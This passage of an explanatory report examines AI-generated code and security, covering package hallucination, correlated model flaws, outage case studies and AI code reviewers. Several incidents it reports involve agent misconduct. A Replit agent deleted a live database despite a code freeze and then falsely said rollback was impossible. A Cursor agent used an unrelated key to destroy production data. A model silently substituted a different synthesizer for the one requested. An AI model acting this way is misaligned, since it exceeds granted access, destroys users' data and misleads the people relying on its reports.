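That count is too low, because Copilot's line suggestions leave no mark and some developers remove the marks that other tools leave. Hanqing Zhao, who founded the project, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that the true number in open-source software was probably five to ten times higher, roughly 400 to 700. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant whose developers relied heavily on AI, had more than 300 advisories, but the researchers could confirm AI's part in only about 20.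 Zhao's multiplier is an informed guess that relies on projects like OpenClaw.

The monthly count rose from 6 in January to 15 in February and 35 in March. Part of the rise must reflect wider use of Claude Code, which normally signs its commits and accounted for 27 of the March cases, according to The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*. OpenClaw's 20 or so cases also make up more than a quarter of the total, so one heavily inspected project can shift the overall trend. The count is decent evidence that AI-written flaws, some of them serious, reach released software, but it is a poor measure of how fast the problem is growing.

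The tracing can also identify the wrong commit as the source of a vulnerability, as it can for ordinary bugs. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) reports that using AI agents to trace the history reduces these errors but does not eliminate them.

Researchers also can't trust every advisory. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 entries from a single GitHub repository and found that 54 of them were AI fabrications. They had still reached the US government's official vulnerability database. Such entries are unlikely to add to the Georgia Tech count, because a made-up flaw has no real fix to trace, but they inflate the total that people compare it with.

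### Packages that don't exist

AI can also make a program unsafe by including packages that don't exist. Packages are ready-made pieces of code that anyone can publish in a public registry, and most software uses them. A language model sometimes invents a package name because it sounds right. Usually the installation fails and somebody corrects the mistake. But if an attacker has noticed the invented name and registered it, the installation succeeds and brings in the attacker's code.

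Spracklen and colleagues, in *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models and measured how often the code named packages that don't exist. At least 5.2 percent of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7 percent of those named by open models didn't exist. The attack needs invented names that come up repeatedly. When the researchers ran the same prompts ten more times, 43 percent of the invented names appeared every time.

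Those models are old now, and today's agents can look up a package before using it. But the look-up works only until an attacker registers the name, because the package then exists and may have a convincing description. A team is safer if it installs only packages from an approved list or refuses any published in the last few days. These rules matter more with agents, which can install and run a package before a person has seen its name.

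### The same flaw in many systems

Zhao says in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that an attacker who finds a pattern in one AI-written project can search thousands of others for it. Suppose a thousand online shops have one serious flaw each. If the flaws are spread evenly over 200 kinds, an attack on one kind works on five shops. If a popular model has written the same flaw into 300 of the shops, one attack works on all 300, even though the total number of flaws is the same.

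Different models share weaknesses. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini the same requests for scripts that automate office work. Nine of the 17 classes of vulnerability appeared in code from all three, and 14 in code from at least two. The study is small, and its classes are so broad that two scripts with the same class of vulnerability may need quite different attacks. Claude Code reviewed the scripts, so any flaw it tends to overlook is missing from the count.

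Wu and colleagues' results allow a rougher but larger check. If the six agents had failed independently, all six would have failed about 107 of the 450 tasks, but they all failed 252. Some of these tasks must be hard for people as well as machines. But when the researchers' security experts read 120 failed attempts, they found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. A flaw that the original project fixed long ago can therefore reappear in an unrelated program.

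Programs shared flaws before AI, since thousands of them may use the same faulty package. But the package's maintainers can fix the package once and send everyone an update. When a model has written the same flaw separately into the code of 300 shops, there is no common source to update, so each shop has to find its own copy. The model's developer can train later versions to avoid the flaw, but this protects only code those versions write.

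Repeated flaws also help defenders, who can search for a known pattern just as attackers can. Using more than one model should help too. At least one of the six agents wrote working and secure code for 44 percent of Wu's tasks, compared with 25 percent for the best agent alone, although someone would still have to identify the secure answer.

### More flaws, or flaws that are harder to find?

People who say AI makes software less secure may mean that it writes more flaws per line, that it increases the total number of flaws, or that its flaws are harder to find. The evidence is strongest for an increase in the total number.

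Comparisons of AI-written and human code disagree, so it remains open whether today's agents write more security flaws per line than people do. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) ran the same scanner over both kinds of code and found the widest security gap in Java. In one category, debugging code that should have been removed before release, one model's code had 17,533 findings and the human code had 1,948. Such code is a real weakness, but it is seldom as dangerous as command injection, and a scanner's findings aren't confirmed vulnerabilities. Kraishan's pull requests, which came from agents in actual use, showed a negligible difference per line.

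The total number of flaws can rise just because there is more code. Flaws per line would have to fall by about 31 percent to offset the 44 percent increase in code that Chen and Stratton estimated, and neither comparison suggests a fall that large. Some of the extra code is internal and hard for outsiders to attack, and AI tools that search for bugs also remove old flaws. More new flaws therefore don't necessarily lead to more successful attacks, but people or tools do have more flaws to catch.

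Pattern-matching scanners miss many security flaws in AI-written code that models can find fairly easily when asked to look. *Broken by Default* (2026) used Z3, a program that searches for inputs satisfying a set of logical conditions, to prove that 1,055 flaws in AI-written code were exploitable. Six common scanning tools together missed 97.8 percent of the proven flaws, but models reviewing their own vulnerable code recognized 70 of 89. Sun and colleagues similarly found that agents identified the flaw they had just written in 69.9 percent of cases. Neither study tested the same tools on human-written flaws, so we can't tell whether flaws in AI-written code are harder to find.

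The mix of flaws may be changing, though. PentesterLab's *How AI-Generated Code Is Changing Secure Code Review* (2025) predicted that AI would make simple, well-documented flaws rarer and leave the subtle ones. The essay offers no data, and PentesterLab sells training in finding subtle flaws. Its prediction roughly holds for SQL injection, which models now avoid in more than four fifths of Veracode's tasks, but not for cross-site scripting, which they fail to prevent in a similar share of tasks.

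Wu's results support the prediction better, because agents did worst where security depended on an unstated rule. One of the vulnerabilities that Georgia Tech traced to Claude Code involved such a rule. OpenClaw checked each sender's display name against a list of people allowed to give it instructions through a chat service, so anyone could get in by changing their display name to one on the list. The comparison worked correctly, so a reviewer would have noticed the flaw only by asking who controls the display name.

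## What individual incidents show: outages, deleted databases and overloaded maintainers

The Georgia Tech researchers could trace the OpenClaw flaw because they had the faulty line, the commit that introduced it and the later fix. After an outage, outsiders usually have much less evidence, often just a company's statement and a few leaks. Even so, a good account of one incident can show one way a failure can happen, and sometimes which safeguard would have prevented it.

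A single incident can't show how common a failure is. Suppose AI writes 42 percent of the changes at a group of companies, and those changes are just as risky as the ones people write. About 42 of every 100 outages caused by faulty changes will then trace back to AI. Each could make a convincing news story, but even all 42 together would not be evidence that AI had made changes riskier. Rates have to come from records that cover many firms, such as Chen and Stratton's bug counts.

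An executive who admits a mistake is a better source on the cause of an incident than an anonymous official describing someone else's mistake. Several of the best-known cases rest on anonymous accounts of this kind.

### Amazon, March 2026

In early March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents within a week. During one, shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times report about a document staff had prepared for a meeting on the incidents. The document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, but the newspaper had seen both versions.

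CNBC also obtained internal documents in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, acknowledged that Amazon had not fully established best practices and safeguards for generative AI. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop.

Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, and said that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its claims.

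These accounts could both be accurate. The deleted reference concerned a pattern over more than half a year, while Amazon's reply covers the outages of about one week. "GenAI-assisted changes" is also a broader category than AI-written code. An engineer who changes a setting because an AI recommended it has made an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code. Whether AI contributed to the longer pattern is still in dispute, and Amazon's reply doesn't address it.

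The deletion doesn't prove a cover-up, because people also remove things from drafts that turn out to be wrong. But Amazon had reasons to play down AI's part. It was pressing its engineers to use AI, and its chief executive had told staff that efficiency gains from AI would let it manage with fewer employees.

Amazon even says the cause of the one incident was unrelated to AI, because its systems let a user's error do more damage than it should have. That explains why the damage spread, but the engineer made the error by following an AI tool's advice. One incident in about four is not evidence of unusual risk. If Amazon's engineers were using AI for half of their changes, we would expect about two of the four incidents to involve AI by chance alone.

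### Microsoft and the FAA, November 2026

On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed worldwide for almost 24 hours and disrupted much of the company's other office software. Accounts of the original fault differ. Roda, in *When nobody checks the work*, follows an early explanation that a network capacity upgrade introduced it. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, describes two separate bugs. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated November 20, attributes the outage to a single hidden defect in Windows, in a configuration that Exchange Online uses but standard Windows installations don't. Microsoft's account is preferable because this report replaces the company's preliminary one, as 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) confirms.

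The defect was in a Windows fix that Microsoft had installed in July on its gateway servers, through which users reach their mailboxes. It did no harm for more than three months. Then, when North American offices were at their busiest, the servers stopped responding under the load. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, and traffic from the chat and meeting service Teams had moved to the same gateways. Microsoft considers that combination normal, and the servers would have handled it without the defect.

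An automatic safeguard then spread the failure by sending traffic from servers that had stopped responding to those that still worked. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which summarizes the preliminary report, reports that nearly 14 percent of capacity was already missing. If the load was spread evenly, each remaining server was already carrying about 16 percent more than usual before the Teams traffic arrived. Every server that failed increased the load on the rest, and in under two hours more than 80 percent had stopped responding.

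Microsoft tests changes in labs, and then on small parts of its network, before it installs them everywhere. But according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026), the labs' hardware and simulated traffic didn't match the conditions the servers later ran under. Testers also concentrate on older, weaker machines because they reasonably expect these to fail first, but this defect did the most damage on newer machines with more processing power.

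Engineers tried rolling back recent updates, which had no effect because the faulty change dated from July, months earlier. About 15 hours after noticing the problem, they started installing a fix that returned the gateway code to an earlier working state. Identifying the July change as the cause was harder than undoing it.

The day after the Microsoft failure began, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the United States. In *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, Hanson (2026) reports that instability spread across 17 of the agency's 22 en route centers, which control aircraft between airports. Traffic resumed nearly five hours later. L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, traced the failure to an incompatibility between two types of router. A recent switch of one circuit from copper wire to fiber had made the problem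 worse, and a flood of messages overwhelmed the network.

L3Harris points out that this happened despite years of testing and qualifying the equipment. Two devices can each pass every test and still fail in a combination that nobody tried. Roda explains that the FAA also had no independent backup because its backup communications ran on the same network. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy partly blamed the contractor, L3Harris, arguing in the Associated Press' *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter* (2026) that the halt could have ended sooner if the company had located the problem faster.

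Three days before the halt, the FAA had expanded SMART, an AI system for planning air traffic, to the whole country. Officials did not link SMART to the outage, and L3Harris's explanation doesn't involve it.

Neither failure has been linked to AI, so the two are a useful baseline. Hidden faults, unrealistic tests and slow diagnosis all caused outages long before AI wrote much code, so finding one of them in an incident that involves AI doesn't show that AI caused it.

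The Microsoft case also shows a gap in the research on public repositories. Kraishan's study followed merged changes for 90 days, and Microsoft's July fix would have counted as a success by that standard.

### The banks, the NSA and the rush to patch

Within days, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and an internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, linked the NSA and bank outages to botched patches for security flaws that AI had found.

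AI models now find such flaws much faster than people did, and attackers can use similar models, so companies are rushing to repair the flaws. In October, Bank of America disclosed that it had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's model Mythos. AI played a different role here than at Amazon. It found the flaws, and none of these accounts establishes that it wrote the repairs. Some coverage used the phrase "AI-driven patches", which doesn't distinguish finding flaws from repairing them.

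The evidence that patches caused the outages is uneven. Warner was more careful than his spokesperson. He called his assessment preliminary and identified no affected systems or common cause, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026). The Washington Sun, a newspaper, went further and reported that bank chiefs and the NSA had told Congress that patches were the cause. Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026) treated that report as an admission. But *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026), from the little-known fact-checking site Crosscheck, notes that the newspaper relied on three anonymous sources. Crosscheck considers official explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA to contradict those sources.

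The NSA's statement neither contradicts nor confirms the patching explanation. The agency attributed its trouble to scheduled routine maintenance, and installing patches is a normal part of maintenance.

*Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026), published on November 24, is a better source. It reports that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed real-time AI cybersecurity patching for the recent glitches. He spoke on the record and runs one of the affected banks, so the explanation is now fairly well supported for Bank of America. It also flatters the bank, since a bank would rather be known for repairing its defenses too eagerly than for carelessness.

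The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, went too far in attributing the week's outages to companies patching on a much larger scale than before. Microsoft had already reported a defect from July, and L3Harris later described a clash between routers. Neither fits his explanation well.

A surge of patches could cause outages. Suppose each patch has a 1 percent chance of breaking something. A bank that installs 20 patches a month has an 18 percent chance of at least one failure in any month. With 200, the chance is 87 percent, even if the bank tests each patch as carefully as before. If rushing doubles the risk per patch, the chance rises to 98 percent.

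Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to test every update fully. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, said that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. Code reviewers have much the same problem when they see only the lines that changed.

Leaving the flaws alone would have been dangerous too. Steinhauer compares the outages to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. That is plausible for old code, which contains a limited number of flaws, but companies keep adding new code, including patches, so the decline may be slower than he expects.

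### Agents that deleted live databases

In two other cases, what the AI did is clear. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose tools let people create software by describing it. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing may change, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible, and Lemkin got the data back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

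In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database and its recent backups within seconds. According to an account published by its founder, Jer Crane, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with credentials. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The key was for managing web addresses, but it allowed every operation, including deletion. The backups were in the same volume. Railway later recovered the data.

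People have done similar damage. In 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts code for other companies, deleted data from the live database server because he mistook it for a replica. GitLab lost about six hours of data, partly because several of its backup methods were not working. Access keys that grant too many permissions and backups that fail along with the original data are old problems.

But Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in a conversation. A human colleague would probably have obeyed it, and a technical barrier would have held whatever the agent did. Speed also matters, because nobody can step in during a deletion that takes seconds.

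Code review would not have helped in either case, because the agents ran commands directly on live systems rather than submitting changes for someone to read. A team could have verified every line of its code and still lost the data. Limiting what each key can do would have prevented the loss, and it takes less work than verification. If a key can only manage web addresses, an agent can't use it to delete a database, and nobody needs to understand or predict the agent's behavior to know that.

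### How curl stopped paying for bug reports

AI can overload the people who maintain software without breaking the software itself. A small team led by Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In 2019, the project began paying a reward, known as a bug bounty, to anyone who reported a real security flaw. Stenberg wrote in January 2026 that it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. But the share of reports that turned out to be real had fallen from over 15 percent to under 5 percent in 2025, and the project ended the rewards in January 2026.

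When 15 percent of reports described real flaws, the team had to read about seven to find one, and at 5 percent it had to read 20. A false report may look just like a true one until somebody checks the code it refers to. A language model can write a detailed, confident report in a minute, and an experienced maintainer may need an hour to refute it. The same problem has reached public vulnerability databases, where JFrog found fabricated entries.

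Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive for badly researched reports, whether or not AI had written them. Report quality fell as AI spread, but the records can't show how many of the poor reports were written by AI and how many by amateurs.

Better models have changed the problem but haven't removed it. By spring 2026, Stenberg was describing fewer worthless reports and many more good ones, which still took up a lot of his time. A good report creates more work than a worthless one because someone has to write, test and release a fix. The banks had the same difficulty, despite having far more staff.

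### What faster coding does to old kinds of failure

How much AI-generated code slows the search for a dormant fault depends on whether engineers can reproduce the failure. Suppose a team merges 100 changes a month and a failure appears after four months, so any of 400 changes might be responsible. If the team can trigger the failure at will, it can test the version from halfway through that period, rule out half of the changes and repeat, which finds the fault in about nine tests. With 36 percent more changes, the team would have 544 to search, but this would take only about ten tests.

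The method fails if the fault appears only under conditions that the team can't recreate, such as peak traffic on powerful servers with some capacity missing. Engineers then have to reason about which change might be responsible, which gets harder as the number of changes grows. It is harder still if an agent wrote the change months ago and no one remembers why.

Undoing an old change also gets harder as people build on it. If the team behind the online shop discovers in November that the delivery rule from July is wrong, the refund and voucher code may already depend on it. A team that merges more changes each month will accumulate these dependencies faster. Staged release normally limits the damage, but it offers little protection against a fault that stays hidden until long after the last stage.

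Installing many changes together also makes it harder to find the one that caused a failure. If a bank installs 40 patches overnight and its payment system fails in the morning, it can remove all 40 and reopen the security holes, or keep customers waiting while it looks for the bad patch. Installing them one at a time would make it obvious which patch caused a failure, but would leave the last flaws open for longer. AI gives the bank more flaws to repair and attackers a better chance of finding those the bank leaves until later.

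### Why AI's part is hard to establish afterwards

AI can be involved in an incident in at least four ways. Amazon denies that a model wrote the faulty code but admits that one advised the person who made the change. In the banks' case, a model found the flaw that someone then repaired badly. In the case of the deleted databases, a model ran the damaging command itself. Each kind of involvement calls for a different remedy, so a count that combines them as "AI incidents" would be of little use.

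The records are also incomplete, because a project's history contains the final change but usually not the conversation that led to it. If the Amazon engineer had typed in the tool's advice without mentioning where it came from, the incident would have looked like an ordinary human error. Forlini asks what the people approving patches saw, and whether an AI tool had exaggerated the danger or recommended too many changes at once. Nobody can answer these questions later unless the company kept the tool's output along with the approval.

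A company's denial may also cover less than it seems to. According to Roda, Microsoft has said that its outage was unrelated to AI agents. That rules out an agent acting on its own in the network, but leaves open whether an AI tool helped to write the July fix. There is no evidence that one did, but the possibility isn't far-fetched, since Microsoft put AI's share of its code at somewhat more than 20 percent in 2025.

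Most of the people who offer explanations have something to gain from them. Nikesh Arora, who blamed some of the November outages on a "deluge of patches", runs the security company Palo Alto Networks. Shah sells AI to businesses and blamed companies for implementing it badly. They may well be right, but engineers with access to the failed systems are much better placed to know, and their employers decide what to publish. Microsoft released a 15-page report on its outage, but Moynihan's explanation is an executive's remark to the press and lacks the technical detail an outsider would need to check it.

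Even complete records would not show what would have happened without AI. At Amazon, an engineer who read the outdated wiki directly might have made the same mistake, or might have noticed signs that the page was out of date, which an AI tool's summary can easily leave out. At the banks, the flaws would have stayed in place without AI to find them. Customers might then have avoided the November outage but had a much worse one later if an attacker found the flaws first.

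## Whether machines can do the checking: AI reviewers, tests and formal proof

An AI model exposed the flaws that Bank of America hired contractors to patch, so AI can already catch some flaws that people missed. If AI could check code as easily as it writes it, the growing volume of code would matter much less. Many teams already rely on AI to review code. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, cites GitHub's figure that more than one in five reviews on its platform involves an agent.

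### How many known bugs AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer reads a proposed change, usually searches the rest of the project, and lists possible faults. Researchers can measure how many it finds by testing it on changes known to be faulty. For *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 such changes from 98 public projects. In half of them, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug before the project accepted the change, while in the other half the bug got past review and somebody reported it later. They gave each AI reviewer the project as it stood at the time, without telling it that the change contained a bug.

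The table shows how often the bug was among an agent's first five findings.

| Model | Bugs that human reviewers caught | Bugs that human reviewers missed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

Opus 5 found 71.9 percent overall, for about three dollars and ten minutes per change. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7 percent.

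The right-hand column matters most, because an AI reviewer is only worth adding if it finds faults that people miss. In the earlier example, where a team's output rose from 100 to 136 changes, the AI reviewer had to catch 26 percent of those faults to keep the number reaching users at 8. If it caught 64.2 percent, about 4 would reach users. The 64.2 percent figure is the best evidence so far that AI can check a good part of what it writes.

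The rate is probably lower in ordinary work. The test includes only bugs that somebody eventually found, and the hardest bugs may still be undiscovered. The projects are also public, so the models may have seen the later repairs during training. Yang and colleagues ran the same test on 800 changes from two large private codebases, whose repairs the models can't have seen, and performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent. Only a fifth of the drop is explained by fewer of the private bugs being visible in the changed lines themselves (22.8 percent, compared with 46.1 percent of the public ones). Even if its rate fell by the full 25.5 percent, Opus 5 would probably stay above 26 percent.

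*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with these results, although its scores look much worse. It tested AI reviewers on 174 changes to public Python projects, and the best found only about a third of the known defects. That low score mostly reflects older models and harder bugs, all of which came to light after the projects had accepted the code. GPT-5 mini found 33.7 percent of the defects in this test and 33.4 percent of the comparable bugs in Yang's. The two teams ran the model in different ways, so the match is partly luck.

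AI reviewers usually look in the right place but often miss the bug. Across six large models, the agents opened the faulty file in 95.6 percent of runs and commented on it in 80.2 percent, but identified the bug in only 56.2 percent. They rarely ran the code.

In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the author's description both said it worked as intended. This is worrying when an AI also writes the descriptions. Microsoft's reviewers said descriptions now contain more of the context they need, but a confident description of what the code should do could easily persuade an AI reviewer that the code does it.

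AI reviewers, like human ones, are less effective on large changes. They also detected a smaller share of the problems in changes that mixed several kinds of file. Human reviewers were relatively better at catching maintainability problems, and AI reviewers at catching severe bugs and reliability problems, which is a good reason to use both.

### False alarms

A detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that flagged every line would find every bug. Yang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 listed about six findings per change. If it did the same for 100 ordinary changes containing 20 faults in total, a team would have about 600 findings to read, about 14 of which would identify those faults. Many of the others might also be useful, but somebody would have to read them to find out.

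Pereira and colleagues found that 78.0 percent of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, were useful, but that it caught only 8.1 percent of the known defects. The 78 percent is approximate because AI models judged usefulness, and the one model compared with people agreed with the majority of three experts on 71.7 percent of comments. The gap is still large enough to show that a team can't judge a reviewer by whether its comments seem sensible. Most of Microsoft's human reviewers said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, but people could say the same about a tool that misses nine in ten defects.

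AI reviewers also reject correct code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) gave five models short programs and asked whether each met its description. Claude 4.5 often accepted no more than 6 or 7 percent of the faulty programs, but it rejected a moderate to high share of the correct ones. More elaborate instructions, such as asking the model to explain its verdict, made these false rejections more common. These models are old by now, but asking a reviewer to try harder is still the obvious way to catch more bugs, and it can also lead the reviewer to reject more correct code. If an agent then "repairs" that code, the change also needs checking and may introduce a new bug.

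Earlier trials found that AI review didn't save much time. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers given AI reviews found more minor issues, but didn't find more of the serious ones or finish sooner. They also cite a 2025 study by Cihan and colleagues of 4,335 pull requests at a company. Developers there acted on many of the automated comments but took longer on average to close a pull request. Newer models find more of the serious bugs, so the controlled study's result may no longer hold.

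### Two reviewers with the same blind spots

A team that doesn't trust one AI reviewer can add a second. Suppose each misses 20 percent of faults. If they miss faults independently, the second catches four fifths of what the first lets through, and together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. If they have exactly the same blind spots, the second contributes nothing and together they still miss 20 percent. Most pairs fall somewhere between these extremes:

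share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of the faults, and their misses have correlation r. The share that both miss is then m² + r × m(1 − m). If m is 0.2 and r is 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12 percent. The second reviewer therefore catches two fifths of the faults the first one missed, instead of the four fifths it would catch if r were 0.

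*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make many of the same errors, particularly when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. So as models improve, their remaining errors may become more alike.

Yang and colleagues tried combining reviews. A single review by GPT-5.6 Sol found 57.3 percent of the bugs on average. Three separate reviews by the same model found 60.8 percent, at about three and a half times the cost, and three reviews by different models found 59.8 percent. If the three reviews by one model had missed bugs independently, they would have found about 92 percent. But another agent merged the three lists before the bugs were counted, and it may have thrown out correct findings, so some of the gap may come from poor merging rather than from the reviews missing the same bugs.

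*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found that a second review helped more when a different model did it. Song used 30 programs and documents written by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude Opus found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by Claude Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the advantage may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model. The evidence is weak in any case, because Song worked alone and has no raw output from the same-model reviews.

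Much stronger evidence comes from programs that several AIs wrote independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested an old idea for making software reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions and using the majority's output. They had 27 programmers each write a program, from the same specification, to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

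Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 programs, written by various agents in three programming languages, on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. They traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were ambiguous or especially hard. Using another model doesn't remove an ambiguity, because every model is given the same specification.

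Voting still greatly reduced failures. The average program failed on 387 of the million inputs, and the average group of three failed on 131. More than two thirds of the possible groups never failed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. When five programs voted, the share of problems with a fully correct result rose from 88 to 91 percent. That was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently, and the figure fell below 30 percent when one model wrote all the versions.

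People and AI seem to miss fewer of the same bugs. In Yang's test, Opus 5 missed 20.4 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 35.8 percent of those they had missed. The two figures would be equal if the AI's misses were independent of people's. The formula's correlation is only about 0.17 here, but this is a rough figure because the two sets of bugs came from different stages of review. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1 percent of the bugs. This assumes that people read as carefully as before, which they may not do if an AI has already approved the change.

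### Tests that repeat the author's mistake

Another review gives a second opinion, while a test actually runs the code. But somebody has to tell the test what the right answer is, and an agent may take that answer from the code it has just written. Take the online shop's delivery code, with its `>` in place of `>=`. An agent that reads this code and writes a test for the boundary could produce:

```python
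def test_order_of_exactly_50():
    assert delivery_fee(Order(total=50)) == 4.90
```

The test passes and covers the one case that exposes the error, so a manager who counts tests or measures how much of the code those tests run would be satisfied. But it records the bug as the intended behavior. When a programmer later corrects the sign, the test fails, and an agent told to make all tests pass might put the bug back.

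An agent that writes tests from the manager's rule, without seeing the code, would test for a fee of zero and catch the error. This precaution is sensible and takes little effort, but it doesn't help with vouchers, which aren't in the rule.

LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026) describes how Sam Aaron, who develops music software, asked a model to make an existing synthesizer called SuperCollider run in a web browser. Half an hour later he had a working demo, but the model had been unable to do what he asked and had built a different synthesizer instead. The obvious test, checking whether the browser made a sound, would have passed. Aaron noticed the substitution because he examined how the demo worked.

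Tests written by people are also unreliable. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 repair tasks from real Python projects, and AI companies used it for years to compare their models. A model receives a description of a problem, changes the code and succeeds if the new code passes hidden tests from the original repair. In 2024, experts had already removed tasks with unfair tests or vague descriptions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 percent.

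In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one particular solution. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description, so most correct solutions failed. In 18.8 percent, the tests were too broad and checked for things that weren't in the description. One task described a single problem, but its tests checked all three problems that the original repair had fixed.

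OpenAI chose the tasks because its model struggled with them, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to all 500. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16 percent of the collection, and nobody audited the tasks it left out. The audit looked for tests that reject correct code, an error that wastes effort but is fairly safe. How often tests accept wrong code matters more for oversight, and an audit of that should look at tasks that models usually pass.

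### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

Passing tests is only part of what a project needs. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, grades whether a project's maintainers would merge an AI's change. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote the tasks for the second version, each spending over 40 hours per task. They also wrote the grading criteria. Some criteria are blocking, which means a solution that fails any of them scores zero overall (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026).

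In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at the October launch, 45.5 percent. Fable 5.2 reached 49.1 percent in a comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A solution that passes every blocking criterion can still lose points on others, so the share of Fable's solutions that pass every blocking criterion must be at least as high as its average score. That share could be 55 or 65 percent, for example, so the score does not mean that maintainers would reject half of Fable's changes.

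Many of the new criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, meaning things a good programmer would infer without being told. If a task describes a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar place, the agent should fix both. If the online shop raises its threshold for free delivery, a change that updates the delivery function but not the banner or the refund code still passes every test of that function.

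The stricter criteria also separated models that had scored closer together. Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6 percent on the previous version of the benchmark to 45.5, while Kimi K3, an open model, fell from 44.2 to 17.7. Cognition observes that models have become very good at following long, careful instructions, which is what most benchmarks test. A team that writes such instructions should therefore get much better results than these scores, but writing them is a large part of the work.

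There is no human score to compare with. Cognition reports that its checks often found cases that the projects' original merged changes had missed, and that it used a different reference solution in 80 percent of tasks. Some of those differences must be matters of taste or fairness, but human-written code that projects had accepted evidently wouldn't always pass the checks either.

### AI that searches existing software for bugs

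Besides reviewing new changes, AI can search code that has been in use for years. Cognition's agent found a security vulnerability in a project's published code during one of its automated checks. People confirmed it, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. Anthropic's model Mythos has found such vulnerabilities on a much larger scale.

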